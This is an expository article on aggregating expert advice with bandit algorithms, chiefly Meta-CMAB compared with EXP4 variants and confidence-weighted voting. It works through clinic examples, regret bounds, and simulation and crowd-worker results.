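5. It gives the treatment with the highest total of predicted value and bonus.
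6. It records the outcome together with the advice vector for that treatment, and uses both when it refits the weights.

The matrix A is λI + Σyyᵀ, where I is the identity matrix and the sum runs over past patients. The weights are θ = A⁻¹b, where b is the sum of past advice vectors, each multiplied by its outcome.

To see what the bonus does, suppose a clinic with two doctors has treated 100 patients. The doctors always agreed, rating the treatment given at 0.8 for half the patients, of whom 80% recovered, and at 0.4 for the other half, of whom 40% recovered. Any two weights that sum to one fit these records perfectly, so the records do not show which doctor is better. With λ = 1, ridge regression gives each doctor a weight of 0.49.

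The doctors disagree for the first time. Both rate drug A at 0.6, but one rates drug B at 0.9 and the other rates it at 0.3. The table shows the totals with α = 0.5.

| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.9, 0.3 |
| Predicted value | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Exploration bonus | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Total | 0.64 | 0.81 |

The drugs have the same predicted value, but drug B has a much larger bonus, so the clinic gives drug B. If the patient recovers, the weights become 0.60 for the doctor who favoured drug B and 0.39 for the other. If the patient does not recover, the weights become 0.34 and 0.64. Whatever the outcome, giving drug A would have changed each weight by less than 0.005, because the doctors agreed about that drug.

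Unusual disagreement therefore leads the clinic to explore, because the outcome helps separate the doctors' contributions. Unusual agreement can too. If two doctors nearly always disagree, the clinic has little evidence about what happens when both rate a treatment highly, so that treatment gets a larger bonus. The doctors do not have to say they are unsure, because the clinic calculates the bonus from their ratings alone.

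Unlike EXP4-IX, LinUCB does not choose treatments at random or divide losses by the probability of each choice. It uses the same weights for both drugs, so a result for drug A also changes the prediction for drug B. Sharing weights helps when outcomes are scarce, but only if ratings relate to recovery in the same way for both drugs.

When the first patient arrives, LinUCB has no records, so all its weights are zero and the choice of treatment depends only on the bonus. The bonus is then proportional to the length of the advice vector, so the clinic gives the treatment with the largest sum of squared ratings. This is usually a treatment the doctors recommend, which is a sensible start if they are competent but a bad one if their advice is inverted.

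### Correcting a shared offset

Suppose N = 10 experts each have a mean squared error of a = 0.04, and the product of any two experts' errors averages c = 0.03. Their average then has a mean squared error of (a − c)/N + c = 0.031, of which 0.03 comes from the error they share.

How much of this error a learned function can remove depends on how regular the error is. If every expert rates everything about 0.17 too high, the shared error is a constant offset, and c is the square of that offset. A linear function with an intercept can subtract the offset, which reduces the mean squared error from 0.031 to 0.001. If the experts overrate some patients and underrate others by equal amounts, the shared error averages zero, and an intercept removes nothing. If the shared error has a constant offset of 0.10 and the rest of it varies from patient to patient, the intercept reduces the mean squared error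 to 0.021.

A more accurate prediction does not always lead to a better decision, since an offset shared by both drugs does not change which one is rated higher. The correction matters when the clinic compares a rating with a fixed standard. Suppose the clinic operates only if the chance of success is at least 0.60. It would operate if the average rating were 0.70, although the true chance is 0.53.

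Correcting an offset that affects only one option requires more than one intercept. Suppose the true success rates are 0.50 for surgery and 0.60 for a drug, but the doctors estimate 0.70 for surgery and 0.60 for the drug. A single intercept moves both predictions by the same amount, so surgery is still rated higher. The clinic needs a separate intercept for each treatment. These are easy to add to the regression, but the version of Meta-CMAB with one function for all options does not have them.

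### Using inverted advice

Now suppose the clinic has one doctor, who always reports 1 minus the true chance of success. If the true chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, regression with an intercept gives an intercept of 1 and a slope of −1. The clinic then predicts 1 minus the doctor's rating, which equals the true chance.

Without an intercept, the best slope has the wrong sign. It equals the average of rating times true chance, which is 1/6, divided by the average squared rating, which is 1/3, giving +0.5. If the true chances for two drugs are 0.9 and 0.2, the doctor reports 0.1 and 0.8, and the clinic predicts 0.05 and 0.40, so it gives the worse drug.

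More data would not solve this problem. If the clinic keeps giving whichever of two drugs the doctor rates higher, the slope falls to about 0.33, but it cannot become negative because ratings and outcomes are never below zero. The exploration bonus doesn't help either, because with only one doctor it is proportional to the rating and so also favours the worse drug.

The clinic can avoid the problem in several ways:

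- It can add a constant input of 1 to every advice vector, and the weight on that input becomes the intercept.
- It can subtract 0.5 from all ratings and outcomes. The doctor's error then becomes a simple change of sign, which a slope of −1 corrects.
- It can add an inverted copy of the doctor. Each rating and its copy add up to 1, so together they provide the missing constant.

The published formula for Meta-CMAB has no intercept. But in simulations, Abels and colleagues found that the method gave negative weights to inverted experts and did well even when every expert was close to completely inverted. These results would be hard to explain without something that works like an intercept, so the simulation code probably includes one or centres the data.

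Another result supports this. In 2021, Abels and colleagues also tested experts who each stated the same confidence for every case. They reported that this did not change Meta-CMAB's performance because a constant input doesn't help LinUCB. But a nonzero constant would help a regression without an intercept by supplying one. Anyone who programs the method from the formula alone would therefore need to add the intercept explicitly.

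Negative weights can help even when no expert is inverted. Suppose two doctors misread the same symptoms, and the second doctor's error is always twice as large as the first's. For a patient whose true chance is 0.50, they might report 0.60 and 0.70. Every weighted average lies between these numbers and is too high. But doubling the first rating and subtracting the second gives 0.50, and the same formula works for every other patient, however large the misreading. The less accurate doctor is useful here because the difference between the two ratings is the amount to subtract from the first.

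The weights 2 and −1 also magnify random errors. If each doctor's rating has an independent random error with variance s, the combination has a random error variance of 5s, compared with s/2 for the simple average. Suppose the first doctor's misreading is typically 0.10, so that the simple average is typically 0.15 too high or too low. The weights 2 and −1 then beat the simple average only if s is below 0.005, meaning a typical random error below about 0.07. Regression would balance removing the misreading against limiting the random error.

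### Patterns that involve more than one expert

No linear function can represent some patterns. Suppose two doctors say whether a patient needs an operation, and the right answer is "yes" exactly when they disagree. This could happen if the second doctor tended to say "yes" for just the patients whose symptoms the first doctor misreads. The second doctor's answer would then show when to reverse the first doctor's.

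| First doctor | Second doctor | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| No (0) | No (0) | No |
| No (0) | Yes (1) | Yes |
| Yes (1) | No (0) | Yes |
| Yes (1) | Yes (1) | No |

Suppose the clinic gives the doctors weights w₁ and w₂ and operates when the weighted sum is above a threshold t. To get the two rows with exactly one "yes" right, w₁ and w₂ must each be above t. To get the row with two "no" answers right, t must be at least 0. Then w₁ + w₂ is above 2t, which is at least t, so the clinic wrongly operates when both doctors say "yes". No choice of weights and threshold gets more than three of the four rows right, even if the weights can be negative.

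Linear regression does worse than that. If the four rows are equally common, neither doctor's answer alone is related to the right answer, so the best linear prediction is 0.5 for every row, which is no better than tossing a coin.

Adding the product of the two answers as a third input solves the problem. The function

first answer + second answer − 2 × first answer × second answer

is 0, 1, 1 and 0 in the four rows, so it is always right. Statisticians call such a product an *interaction*, because the effect of one input depends on the value of another.

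An exact reversal like this must be rare, but weaker interactions are plausible. For example, agreement between two doctors who trained together may be weaker evidence than agreement between two who did not. But a clinic does not know in advance which interactions matter. Ten experts form 45 pairs and 32 experts form 496, and each pair's product adds a weight that the clinic has to estimate from its records.

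The original hypothesis includes such patterns, and Meta-CMAB can in principle find them. A clinic could replace LinUCB with a contextual bandit algorithm that fits curves or decision trees. However, Abels and colleagues used linear functions in their tests, so their results are not evidence that interactions improve decisions.

### Adding confidence to the function

Advice should count for more when the expert is confident, but a learned function can capture this only if it multiplies advice by confidence. A linear function that treats them as separate inputs can only add a fixed multiple of the confidence to the prediction, so it gives the advice the same weight however confident the expert is.

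Suppose a heart specialist and a lung specialist advise a clinic where half the patients have heart disease and half have lung disease. For patients in their own specialty, the specialists report the true chance of success with a confidence of 1. For the others, they guess at random and honestly report a confidence of 0.5. An obvious good rule is to follow the specialist who is confident.

A linear function that takes advice and confidence as separate inputs can't represent this rule. If the true chances and the guesses are both spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best such function is the simple average, with a weight of 0.5 on each specialist's advice and zero on each confidence.

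For one heart patient, drug A has a 0.8 chance of working and drug B has a 0.4 chance. The heart specialist reports these figures, while the lung specialist guesses 0.2 and 0.9. The averages are 0.50 for A and 0.65 for B, so the clinic gives drug B. If the clinic multiplies each specialist's ratings by (2 × confidence − 1), the lung specialist's guesses get a weight of zero because their confidence is 0.5, and the clinic gives drug A. The older confidence-weighted vote also ignores an expert with a confidence of 0.5, because its weights also depend on confidence.

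The 2021 version of Meta-CMAB fits a linear function to 2N inputs, a rating and a confidence from each of N experts. If an expert states the same confidence about every option for a patient, that confidence shifts all the predictions equally and cannot affect the choice. If the expert states different confidences for different options, the function can favour or avoid the options the expert is confident about, but it still gives the expert's advice the same weight for every option.

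Abels and colleagues reported that inaccurate confidence harmed the confidence-weighted vote but did not reduce Meta-CMAB's performance. The linear version is protected partly because it makes little use of confidence, so it also misses most of the benefit when confidence is accurate. They suggested that future work should try "a more purposeful integration of confidence". A simple first step would be to include the product of each expert's advice and confidence, which adds only one input per expert.

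### Three possible gains over averaging

As the examples show, a method can go beyond weighted averaging by correcting offsets, using negative weights, or using interactions. The table shows which methods can do each.

| Method | Corrects offsets | Uses negative weights | Uses interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | No | No | No |
| Weighted average with inverted copies | No | In effect | No |
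| Confidence-weighted vote | No | If confidence is below 0.5 | Only between an expert's advice and confidence |
| Linear function with an intercept | Yes | Yes | No |
| Linear function with an intercept and products | Yes | Yes | Those the clinic includes |

A linear Meta-CMAB can therefore achieve at most the first two gains. Correcting an offset changes its choice only if the offset differs between options, and then it needs a separate intercept for each option. When the task is to choose the best of several treatments, most of its advantage over averaging must come from the weights.

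That means the two approaches differ less than the hypothesis suggests, because inverted copies can achieve much of what negative weights do. For the two doctors who misread the same symptoms, a clinic could give a weight of 2/3 to the first doctor and 1/3 to an inverted copy of the second. The resulting prediction, 1/3 plus a third of the true chance, is wrong but puts the treatments in the right order.

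Meta-CMAB's practical advantage over EXP4 is that it finds the weights by regression. EXP4 weights each expert by the quality of its own advice, whereas regression weights each expert by how much it adds to the others' advice. Regression can therefore keep using a group of experts, including a poor one whose errors help to correct a better one's.

### What the regret bounds guarantee

Abels and colleagues also compare the methods' worst-case guarantees. Let *misfit* mean how far a set of predictions is from the true expected rewards. With K options, N experts and T rounds, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the bounds on regret against the best option are:

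- **EXP4-IX:** √(KT) + T × misfit of the best expert
- **Meta-CMAB:** √(NT) + T × √N × misfit of the best linear combination

The reward lost while learning grows with the square root of KT for EXP4-IX, where K is the number of options, and with the square root of NT for Meta-CMAB, where N is the number of experts. Meta-CMAB therefore has the advantage when a few experts advise on many options.

The misfit terms grow in proportion to T, so they determine which bound is better in the long run. A linear combination can fit at least as well as the best expert, because it can give that expert a weight of 1 and the others zero. But its bound multiplies the misfit by √N. When the true function isn't linear, small misfits in past cases can distort many weights, and these distortions can add up in the prediction for a new case. Meta-CMAB therefore has the better long-run bound only if the best combination's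 misfit is less than 1/√N of the best expert's. If the best doctor's misfit is 0.20, the best combination's must be below 0.10 with four doctors and below 0.02 with 100.

Averaging unbiased experts does not achieve this. Suppose the experts' errors are independent and each expert has a mean squared error of 0.04, or a typical error of 0.20. The typical error of the average is 0.10 for four experts and 0.02 for a hundred. Multiplying by √N gives 0.20 in both cases, so the penalty is the same as for a single expert.

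The penalty is higher when errors are correlated. If c = 0.02, the average of four experts has a typical error of 0.16, and multiplying by two gives a penalty of 0.32 per patient. For a hundred experts, the typical error is 0.14 and the penalty is 1.42. A clinic can lose at most 1 on each patient, so with a hundred experts the bound gives no guarantee.

The bound is more favourable to Meta-CMAB when the experts are biased in ways a linear function can undo. If all four doctors report 1 minus the true chance, a linear function with an intercept has no misfit, while even the best doctor's misfit is very large. Adding inverted copies of the doctors would remove this advantage, because the best copy would also have none. The two doctors who misread the same symptoms are a clearer case for Meta-CMAB, because the right combination of their reports is exact even though neither doctor and neither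 inverted copy is accurate alone.

Meta-CMAB's guarantee assumes that the relation between advice and reward stays the same over time, which EXP4-IX's guarantee against the best single expert does not. If a doctor stops overrating surgery after a training course, the old records will make the regression less accurate. Meta-CMAB's guarantee also assumes that the squares of the best weights add up to at most 1. This is true of every weighted average, but not of the weights 2 and −1, whose squares add up to 5. Larger weights weaken the guarantee, so it is weakest for some of the corrections that only a learned function can make.

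These are again worst-case figures. In the simulations by Abels and colleagues, Meta-CMAB usually earned more reward than EXP4-IX, even with groups of similar experts who were all better than chance.

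## Tests with simulated experts and crowd workers

Regret bounds describe the worst case, so it takes experiments to compare the methods on more ordinary problems. Abels and colleagues tested Meta-CMAB on simulated experts in 2020 and on systematically biased experts in 2021. The revised 2023 paper added new simulations and answers from crowd workers.

The 2020 experts were ignorant but not systematically biased. Abels and colleagues gave each one 100 practice rounds on the correct task, but these covered only about a quarter of the possible cases, much as a doctor might have seen only some kinds of patient. They tested 32 experts with two options and two experts with 32 options. When the experts stated no confidence, Meta-CMAB did significantly better than the alternatives in the test with 32 experts. In the test with two experts, Meta-MAB did about as well as Meta-CMAB even though it follows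 only one expert at a time, unsurprisingly, since there was little advice to combine.

### How the 2021 experiment created bias

In 2021, Abels and colleagues trained each expert on a distorted copy of the task. Two numbers between 0 and 1 describe each case, and could stand for a patient's age and blood pressure. Each option has its own function that maps these two numbers to its chance of success.

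The landscapes come from a method called Perlin noise, which programmers often use to generate natural-looking patterns. It works as follows:

1. Place arrows of equal length on a 5 × 5 grid, each pointing in a random direction.
2. For any point in the landscape, take the four nearest arrows. Calculate the dot product of each arrow with the line from the arrow's position to the point. The result is positive if the point lies ahead of the arrow and negative if it lies behind.
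3. Blend the four results into one height between 0 and 1.

This produces several hills and valleys with gradual slopes between them. The decision-maker sees only a success or a failure, not the height, so learning the landscape from scratch takes many trials.

The researchers created a biased expert by rotating the arrows. Small rotations move the hills slightly, and random rotations produce an unrelated landscape. Rotating every arrow by 180 degrees turns each hill into a valley, so an option with a 0.8 chance of success appears to the expert to have a 0.2 chance.

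The *distance* between two landscapes is the average squared difference in height over all cases and options, divided by the largest average possible. If the true and distorted landscapes have the same average height and the same spread, the distance has a simple relation to their correlation r:

distance = (1 − r) / 2

At distance 0, the expert has practised on the true task and r is 1. At distance 0.5, r is 0, so the expert's landscape has no relation to the true one. At distance 1, r is −1 and the landscape is completely inverted. Advice at distance 0.5 is therefore less useful than advice at distance 1, although its errors are smaller on average.

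The researchers tried four and 32 options with four and 32 experts. Each expert practised for 100 rounds per option, or 400 rounds for four options and 3,200 for 32, and then advised on 1,000 decisions in the true landscape. The researchers scaled the total reward so that 0 was the worst possible result and 1 the best. Choosing at random scores about 0.5.

They also varied how the experts differed. In a *homogeneous* group, all the experts are about equally far from the truth, as similarly trained professionals might be. In a *heterogeneous* group, the experts are spread evenly over a range of distances from the truth, like workers recruited online. In a *polarised* group, half the experts are at each end of that range, like a committee with two political camps. The table gives three examples.

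| Average distance | Homogeneous | Heterogeneous | Polarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | All near 1/6 | From 0 to 1/3 | Half near 0, half near 1/3 |
| 1/2 | All near 1/2 | From 0 to 1 | Half near 0, half near 1 |
| 5/6 | All near 5/6 | From 2/3 to 1 | Half near 2/3, half near 1 |

### Results as the bias increased

The test compared Meta-CMAB with Meta-MAB, EXP4.P and a simple average, which chose the option with the highest average rating. EXP4.P is a later, more stable version of EXP4. In this test, both EXP4.P and Meta-MAB had an extra imaginary expert whose advice was random. The table summarises the results for homogeneous groups that stated no confidence.

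| Method | Distance below 0.5 | Distance 0.5 | Distance above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | Falls as distance grows | About the same as chance | Worse than chance |
| EXP4.P and Meta-MAB | Fall as distance grows | Slightly better than chance | Can fall back on random choices |
| Meta-CMAB | Falls as distance grows | Its weakest result, but still the best | Recovers as distance grows |

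Beyond a distance of 0.5, the experts' advice tends to be the opposite of the truth. EXP4.P can give such experts a weight close to zero, but not a negative weight. With no good expert to follow, it gradually moves its weight to the imaginary expert and so chooses at random. Its performance improved slightly as the distance approached 1, because very bad experts are easy to recognise.

In 100 runs with 32 experts, Abels and colleagues compared the weights each method learned with the reward each expert would have earned alone. Meta-CMAB's weights rose with the expert's expected reward. They were negative for experts whose advice ran opposite to the truth, so the method could use that advice by inverting it.

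The learning methods did better in heterogeneous groups because they could find the good experts. The simple average changed little, since it depends on the group's average quality. The improvement was largest at an average distance of 0.5, where a heterogeneous group includes some nearly perfect experts and some nearly inverted ones, and Meta-CMAB can use both.

Suppose four experts have distances of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, so their correlations with the truth are 0.8, 0.2, −0.2 and −0.8. If their distortions are independent, their simple average is uncorrelated with the truth. The best linear combination has a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.8 for the best expert, mostly because it subtracts the worst expert's ratings from the best expert's.

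The results for polarised groups resembled those for heterogeneous groups, except that EXP4.P and Meta-MAB did slightly better. A wide gap between good and bad experts makes it easier to find a good one.

Increasing the number of experts from four to 32 helped Meta-CMAB overall, because each added expert gave it another input. The larger group helped EXP4.P and Meta-MAB only when the distance was below 0.5. Above that, they did worse than with four experts because they had more bad experts to reject before settling on the imaginary one. Adding options improved the simple average when the experts were better than chance, because good experts were then more likely to find an option with a high reward. It made the average worse when they were not, because inverted experts were more likely to find one with a low reward.

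### How much the learner had to discover

In homogeneous groups, Meta-CMAB's recovery beyond 0.5 depends on very little information. Suppose every expert has learned its own landscape perfectly, and the experts' distortions are independent of one another. If each expert has a correlation of r with the truth, the simple average of N experts has a correlation of

r / √(r² + (1 − r²)/N)

The table applies this formula to three distances.

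| Distance | One expert | Average of 4 | Average of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | −0.50 | −0.76 | −0.96 |

The figures for 0.25 and 0.75 differ only in sign. At a distance of 0.75, the average of 32 experts is almost completely inverted, so subtracting it from 1 would give an excellent guide to the truth. The best linear rule gives every expert the same weight, positive at 0.25 and negative at 0.75. The clinic therefore only has to learn whether to follow the group's advice or reverse it. A clinic that used a simple average and reversed it after a run of bad results would get most of the benefit.

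Distance 0.5 is harder. The experts' correlations with the truth average zero, but some will be slightly positive and others slightly negative. If half the experts have a correlation of 0.1 and half −0.1, a simple average is still useless, but a linear combination that gives each expert the right sign has a correlation with the truth of 0.20 with four experts and 0.49 with 32. This may be why Meta-CMAB still beat the alternatives at this distance. It also had to learn a separate sign for each expert, which would explain why it learned more slowly there than at any other distance, but it came close to its final performance after about 200 decisions.

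The simulated bias is also unusually easy to correct. If the distortions are independent, the only error that experts in a homogeneous group share is a straight-line function of the truth. At a distance of 0.75, for example, the average advice of a large group is about 0.30 when the true chance is 0.90, and about 0.60 when the true chance is 0.30. One linear formula corrects the average in every case. The senior doctor's students, by contrast, share an error that affects only patients with certain symptoms. The 2021 experiment did not include such shared misreadings, so it provides little evidence about whether Meta-CMAB can correct them.

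The conditions were also favourable because each expert kept the same bias for all 1,000 decisions and the learner's feedback always came from the true landscape. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that the method requires objective feedback.

The tests also did not include a decision-maker who ignored the experts and learned directly from the cases. With four options, 1,000 decisions allow 250 trials per option, and each expert had practised for only 100. A new learner given the two numbers describing each case might therefore have learned the true landscape better than any expert had learned its distorted one. With 32 options, it would have had only about 31 trials per option, so expert advice would have been more useful. Abels and colleagues intend the method for cases that are hard to turn into data, but the simulated cases were already described by numbers.

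### Removing the worse half of the experts

Abels and colleagues argued that even weak experts can contribute to a decision. To test this, they ranked the experts with hindsight, removed the worse half, and reran the experiment. A clinic could not rank its experts this way in advance, but comparing the two runs shows which methods used the weak experts.

- **The simple average** did worse without them when the distance was below 0.5, since most of those removed were still better than chance. It did better without them beyond 0.5.
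- **EXP4.P and Meta-MAB** improved slightly in both cases, because they had fewer experts to search through.
- **Meta-CMAB** did worse without them in every type of group.

In heterogeneous groups, Meta-CMAB lost most at an average distance of 2/3. The full group then ranges from 1/3 to 1, with correlations from 0.33 down to −1. Removing the worse half leaves only the experts between 1/3 and 2/3, whose advice carries the least information because their correlations are between 0.33 and −0.33.

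The evidence from homogeneous groups is weaker because halving the number of experts reduces accuracy even if all of them are equally good. If each expert's correlation with the truth is 0.5, going from 32 experts to 16 reduces the correlation of their average from 0.96 to 0.92. Removing a random half would have shown how much of the loss came from having a smaller group and how much from losing the weak experts.

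### The revised experiments

In the revised paper, Abels and colleagues dropped the landscapes and set the experts' errors directly. *Misspecification*, written ε, determines how far an expert's estimates are from the true expected rewards, and they reported results for values from 0.1 to 0.9. When every option is worth either 0 or 1, an error of 0.9 means that the expert's estimate is nearly always closer to the wrong value. They also set polarisation to a low, medium or high level (0.1, 0.5 or 0.9), so they could vary the size of the experts' errors and the division within the group separately, whereas in 2021 the average distance determined both. They ran separate tests on classification and regression problems.

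The revised tests covered a much wider range of problems, with 4 to 128 experts, 4 to 128 options, and 10 to 10,000 decisions. Meta-CMAB was ahead of the alternatives after 10 decisions and passed the best single expert after about 100.

These results answer one objection to the 2021 experiment, that none of the competing methods could invert bad advice unless the experts stated their confidence. The revised tests included a version of EXP4 with an inverted copy of each expert, and used the newer EXP4-IX instead of EXP4.P.

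However, EXP4-IX had a different disadvantage in these tests. Each expert put all its probability on the option it rated highest, and the algorithm drew an option at random from the weighted average of these probabilities. This is the same as following one expert picked at random, with a higher chance for experts with more weight. When the experts' quality does not change over time, such a method cannot be expected to earn more than the best expert.

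With three independent doctors who are each right 70% of the time, EXP4-IX stays at 70% accuracy however long it learns, while a majority vote reaches 78%. Adding inverted copies of the experts raises the limit on accuracy when the best copy is better than the best real expert, but the algorithm still can't combine several opinions about the same patient.

Part of Meta-CMAB's lead over EXP4-IX could therefore come from combining the ratings before choosing, which a weighted average can also do. This would help explain the lead after 10 decisions, when there are too few outcomes to estimate even four weights well. A fairer comparison would be with a method that learns nonnegative weights for the experts and their inverted copies, averages the ratings, and always chooses the option with the highest average. If Meta-CMAB beat that method, the gain would have to come from how it estimates the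 weights or from corrections that inverted copies cannot make.

Meta-CMAB was linear in these tests, so signed linear weights were enough for every result in both sets of simulations. The experiments are good evidence that a clinic should be able to reverse an expert's advice, but not that it needs interaction terms.

### Tests with crowd workers

The revised paper also tested the methods on answers from people recruited online, who were given no artificial bias. Abels and colleagues used three tasks:

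- **Duchenne smiles.** Workers judged whether a smile was of the Duchenne type, which involves the muscles around the eyes and which many psychologists regard as a sign of real enjoyment. Each test had about 250 rounds.
- **Web-page relevance.** Workers judged whether a web page was relevant to a search. Each test had about 30 rounds.
- **Emotions.** Workers rated emotions. Each test had about 20 rounds.

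Four workers at a time served as the experts. The simple average came first only on emotions.

The short length of the emotions test may explain that result. Estimating four weights from n outcomes adds roughly 4/n of the noise variance to the squared error of an ordinary regression, which is about 20% after 20 rounds but less than 2% after 250. The simple average has no weights to estimate, so it performs as well in the first round as in the last. But the web-page test was only slightly longer, so the number of rounds may not be the whole explanation. Reasonable people also disagree about emotions, and if the workers' differences were mostly random, equal weights would have been close to the best ones.

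A more serious problem is that some items had no known correct answer, so the researchers used a fifth worker's answer as the truth. This is a reasonable way to detect a careless or unusual worker among the four, because such a worker will often disagree with the fifth, but it cannot detect a bias that all five share.

A rule that corrected such a bias would appear wrong, just as an accurate doctor looks too pessimistic when a clinic's records overstate how often surgery succeeds. Results from these items therefore favour the simple average whenever the workers share a bias, and cannot show whether a learned function can remove it.

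The smile test is the most informative of the three because it gave the method the most time to learn. But it had only four workers, and there is no particular reason to expect many of them to be worse than chance. The largest gains in the simulations came from groups in which many experts gave inverted advice, and the crowd-worker tasks are unlikely to have produced such groups.

### Later tests on people and language models

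Later work has used human judgements in which bias is easier to find. In *Mitigating Biases in Collective Decision-Making*, a study about fake news, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2024) collected people's judgements of news headlines that involved sensitive characteristics. Individuals made recurring errors, which carried over into the group's decisions. The errors depended on the participants' demographic characteristics, the category of the headline and how the researchers presented the information. Aggregation methods that learn from outcomes improved accuracy.

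This is closer to real-world systematic bias than the distorted landscapes or the smile test. The bias also seems less regular than in the simulations. If a person is misled by some kinds of headline but not others, a single weight for that person, positive or negative, can correct only part of the error. *Wisdom from Diversity* addresses this problem in groups that include language models.

*Online Mixture of Experts* (Liu and Etesami, 2025) improves weighted voting instead of replacing it. Liu and Etesami object that EXP4 is designed only to match the best single expert, when a committee could do better. Their main method estimates how often each expert is right, adds a margin for uncertainty, and calculates the voting weights that would make the committee most accurate. After each vote, it scores every expert's answer and updates the estimates. A second method gives each expert one vote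 but removes those who would make the committee less accurate.

The tests used panels of language models and compared both methods with general bandit algorithms, which had to search for a good committee or set of weights.

| Task | Method | Models | Accuracy | Competing method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | Learned weights | 9 | 92.7% | 60.4% |
| Yes-or-no questions | Learned weights | 5 | 73.5% | 69.4% |
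| Common-sense questions | Equal votes after removals | 3 of 5 | 81.0% | 66.4% |

Liu and Etesami did not compare their methods with Meta-CMAB, and the table should not be read as evidence against it. Their weights cannot be negative, so a model that is usually wrong can at most be ignored. Their methods also learn from the score of every model's answer in every round, whereas the clinic sees only the result of the treatment it gives. The formula for a committee's accuracy assumes that the models' errors are independent, which Kohli's panel of nine language models clearly contradicts. The study does show that learned weighting can outperform the best single expert, which EXP4-IX did not do in the revised simulations.

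## Whether the experts' stated confidence helps

A doctor who knows which cases are hard can warn the clinic before making a mistake, whereas a track record shows a weakness only afterwards. A confidence-weighted vote treats every doctor's stated confidence as accurate. A rule learned from past reports and outcomes can instead discount the confidence of a doctor who exaggerates, or even reverse the advice of one who tends to be wrong when sure.

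The vote in Abels and colleagues' 2020 study on confidence multiplies each expert's ratings by the log-odds of their stated confidence and picks the option with the highest total. The weights are very sensitive to confidence near 0 or 1. A confidence of 0.6 has a weight of 0.41 and a confidence of 0.99 has a weight of 4.60, so one expert who claims 0.99 outweighs eleven who each claim 0.6. This is right if the claims are accurate and the experts' errors are independent. But if the expert who claims 0.99 is right only 70% of the time, their weight should be 0.85, and three of the others should be enough to outvote them.

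### Confidence combined with a track record

Abels and colleagues also proposed a compromise, EXP4.P+CON, which starts with the experts' stated confidence and corrects it using their track records. For each patient, the clinic multiplies each doctor's learned weight by c / (1 − c), the odds corresponding to the doctor's stated confidence c, and rescales the results to sum to one.

Suppose two doctors state confidences of 0.9 and 0.6, which correspond to odds of 9 and 1.5. With no track record, the first doctor gets 86% of the weight. If the second doctor's advice then proves much better, and the second doctor's learned weight grows to twelve times the first's, multiplying the odds by the learned weights gives a ratio of 9 to 18. The second doctor now gets two thirds of the weight, despite being less confident.

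The odds are always positive, so this method can ignore a doctor who reports a confidence of 0.2, but it cannot reverse the advice the way the vote does. Using odds also gives confident doctors more weight than the vote's log-odds do. If one doctor claims 0.99 and eleven claim 0.6, the confident doctor gets 51% of the weight in the vote but starts with 86% in EXP4.P+CON. The clinic therefore relies on the doctors' track records to correct for exaggerated confidence, which can distort its early decisions.

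In 2021, Abels and colleagues changed the formula so that confidence counts about as much as 100 earlier rounds of experience. With 32 experts, four options and 1,000 decisions, the new formula gives an expert with a confidence of 1 only about 4.4 times the starting weight of one with a confidence of 0. They treated confidence similarly in Meta-MAB, where a confidence of 0.7 adds 70 imaginary successes and 30 imaginary failures to the expert's record.

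### The 2020 experiment

Abels and colleagues reused the set-up from their 2020 test of Meta-CMAB, in which each simulated expert knew only a quarter of the problem space. Each run had 1,000 decisions, and they repeated each test 1,000 times, with new experts and a new task each time.

They tried two kinds of confidence:

- **Overall confidence** is one number per expert. It converts the expert's regret to the scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (perfect), with random choice at 0.5. For example, if the worst possible regret is 500 and random choice has a regret of 200, an expert with a regret of 100 gets a confidence of 0.74.
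- **Case-by-case confidence** is a separate number for each option in each round. It equals 0.5 + (1 − σ)/2, where σ is the expert's uncertainty on a scale from 0 to 1. An expert with no relevant experience reports 0.5, and one with no remaining uncertainty reports 1.

An expert could not know its exact overall confidence in advance, but Abels and colleagues argue that experts can estimate it from experience. Case-by-case confidence is easier to obtain from a learning algorithm, which already calculates its uncertainty to decide when to explore. Before the researchers added noise, this confidence could not fall below 0.5, so an expert could report knowing nothing about an option but not that its advice was probably wrong.

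Accurate overall confidence improved both the vote and EXP4.P in nearly every comparison, and the vote gained more. Abels and colleagues explain that EXP4.P can learn to depart from the stated confidence, which hurts it when the confidence is right. With 32 experts, case-by-case confidence improved both methods further because it showed which experts knew about the options at hand. With only two experts, neither method seemed able to do much better than the better expert.

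The better form of advice also depended on the number of experts. Without stated confidence, EXP4.P did better with a separate rating for each option when there were 32 experts and two options, but with probabilities divided among the options when there were two experts and 32 options. With few experts and many options, a single overestimate of a bad option can easily determine which option is chosen.

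### What noise does to the vote

To simulate unreliable confidence, Abels and colleagues replaced each expert's true confidence c with a random draw from the distribution

Beta(1 + c/η, 1 + (1 − c)/η)

where η is the noise level. The table shows what this does to an expert whose true confidence is 0.80.

| Noise level η | Average report | Standard deviation | Share of reports below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
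| 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.04 | Almost none |
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.12 | 3% |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 34% |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 48% |

The last column helps explain why noise harms the vote so much. A confidence report below 0.5 gives the expert a negative weight, so at a noise level of 1 the vote reverses this good expert's advice about a third of the time. EXP4.P+CON never reverses advice, and its learned weights can counteract a bad report.

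EXP4.P+CON and the vote both performed worse as the experts' confidence became noisier, but the vote's performance fell much more. Abels and colleagues therefore recommend EXP4.P+CON when confidence is likely to be noisy, and ignoring confidence when it is extremely noisy.

### The 2021 comparison with Meta-CMAB

In 2021, Abels and colleagues repeated the test with systematically biased experts and added Meta-CMAB for comparison. They calculated each expert's overall confidence in hindsight, from the reward that expert would have earned alone. With this accurate confidence, the vote improved greatly and performed about as well as Meta-CMAB.

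This is because hindsight confidence gave the vote much of the information that Meta-CMAB had to learn. An expert whose advice was opposite to the truth had a confidence below 0.5, so the vote gave it a negative weight from the first decision, while Meta-CMAB had to learn this from outcomes. Abels and colleagues note that such complete information about the experts is rarely available in practice.

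When confidence was noisy, the vote quickly fell behind the other methods, and at high noise levels it approached random choice. The performance of EXP4.P and Meta-MAB dropped less because they could learn to deviate from the reported confidence. Noise did not affect Meta-CMAB, which did not use confidence that stayed the same in every round.

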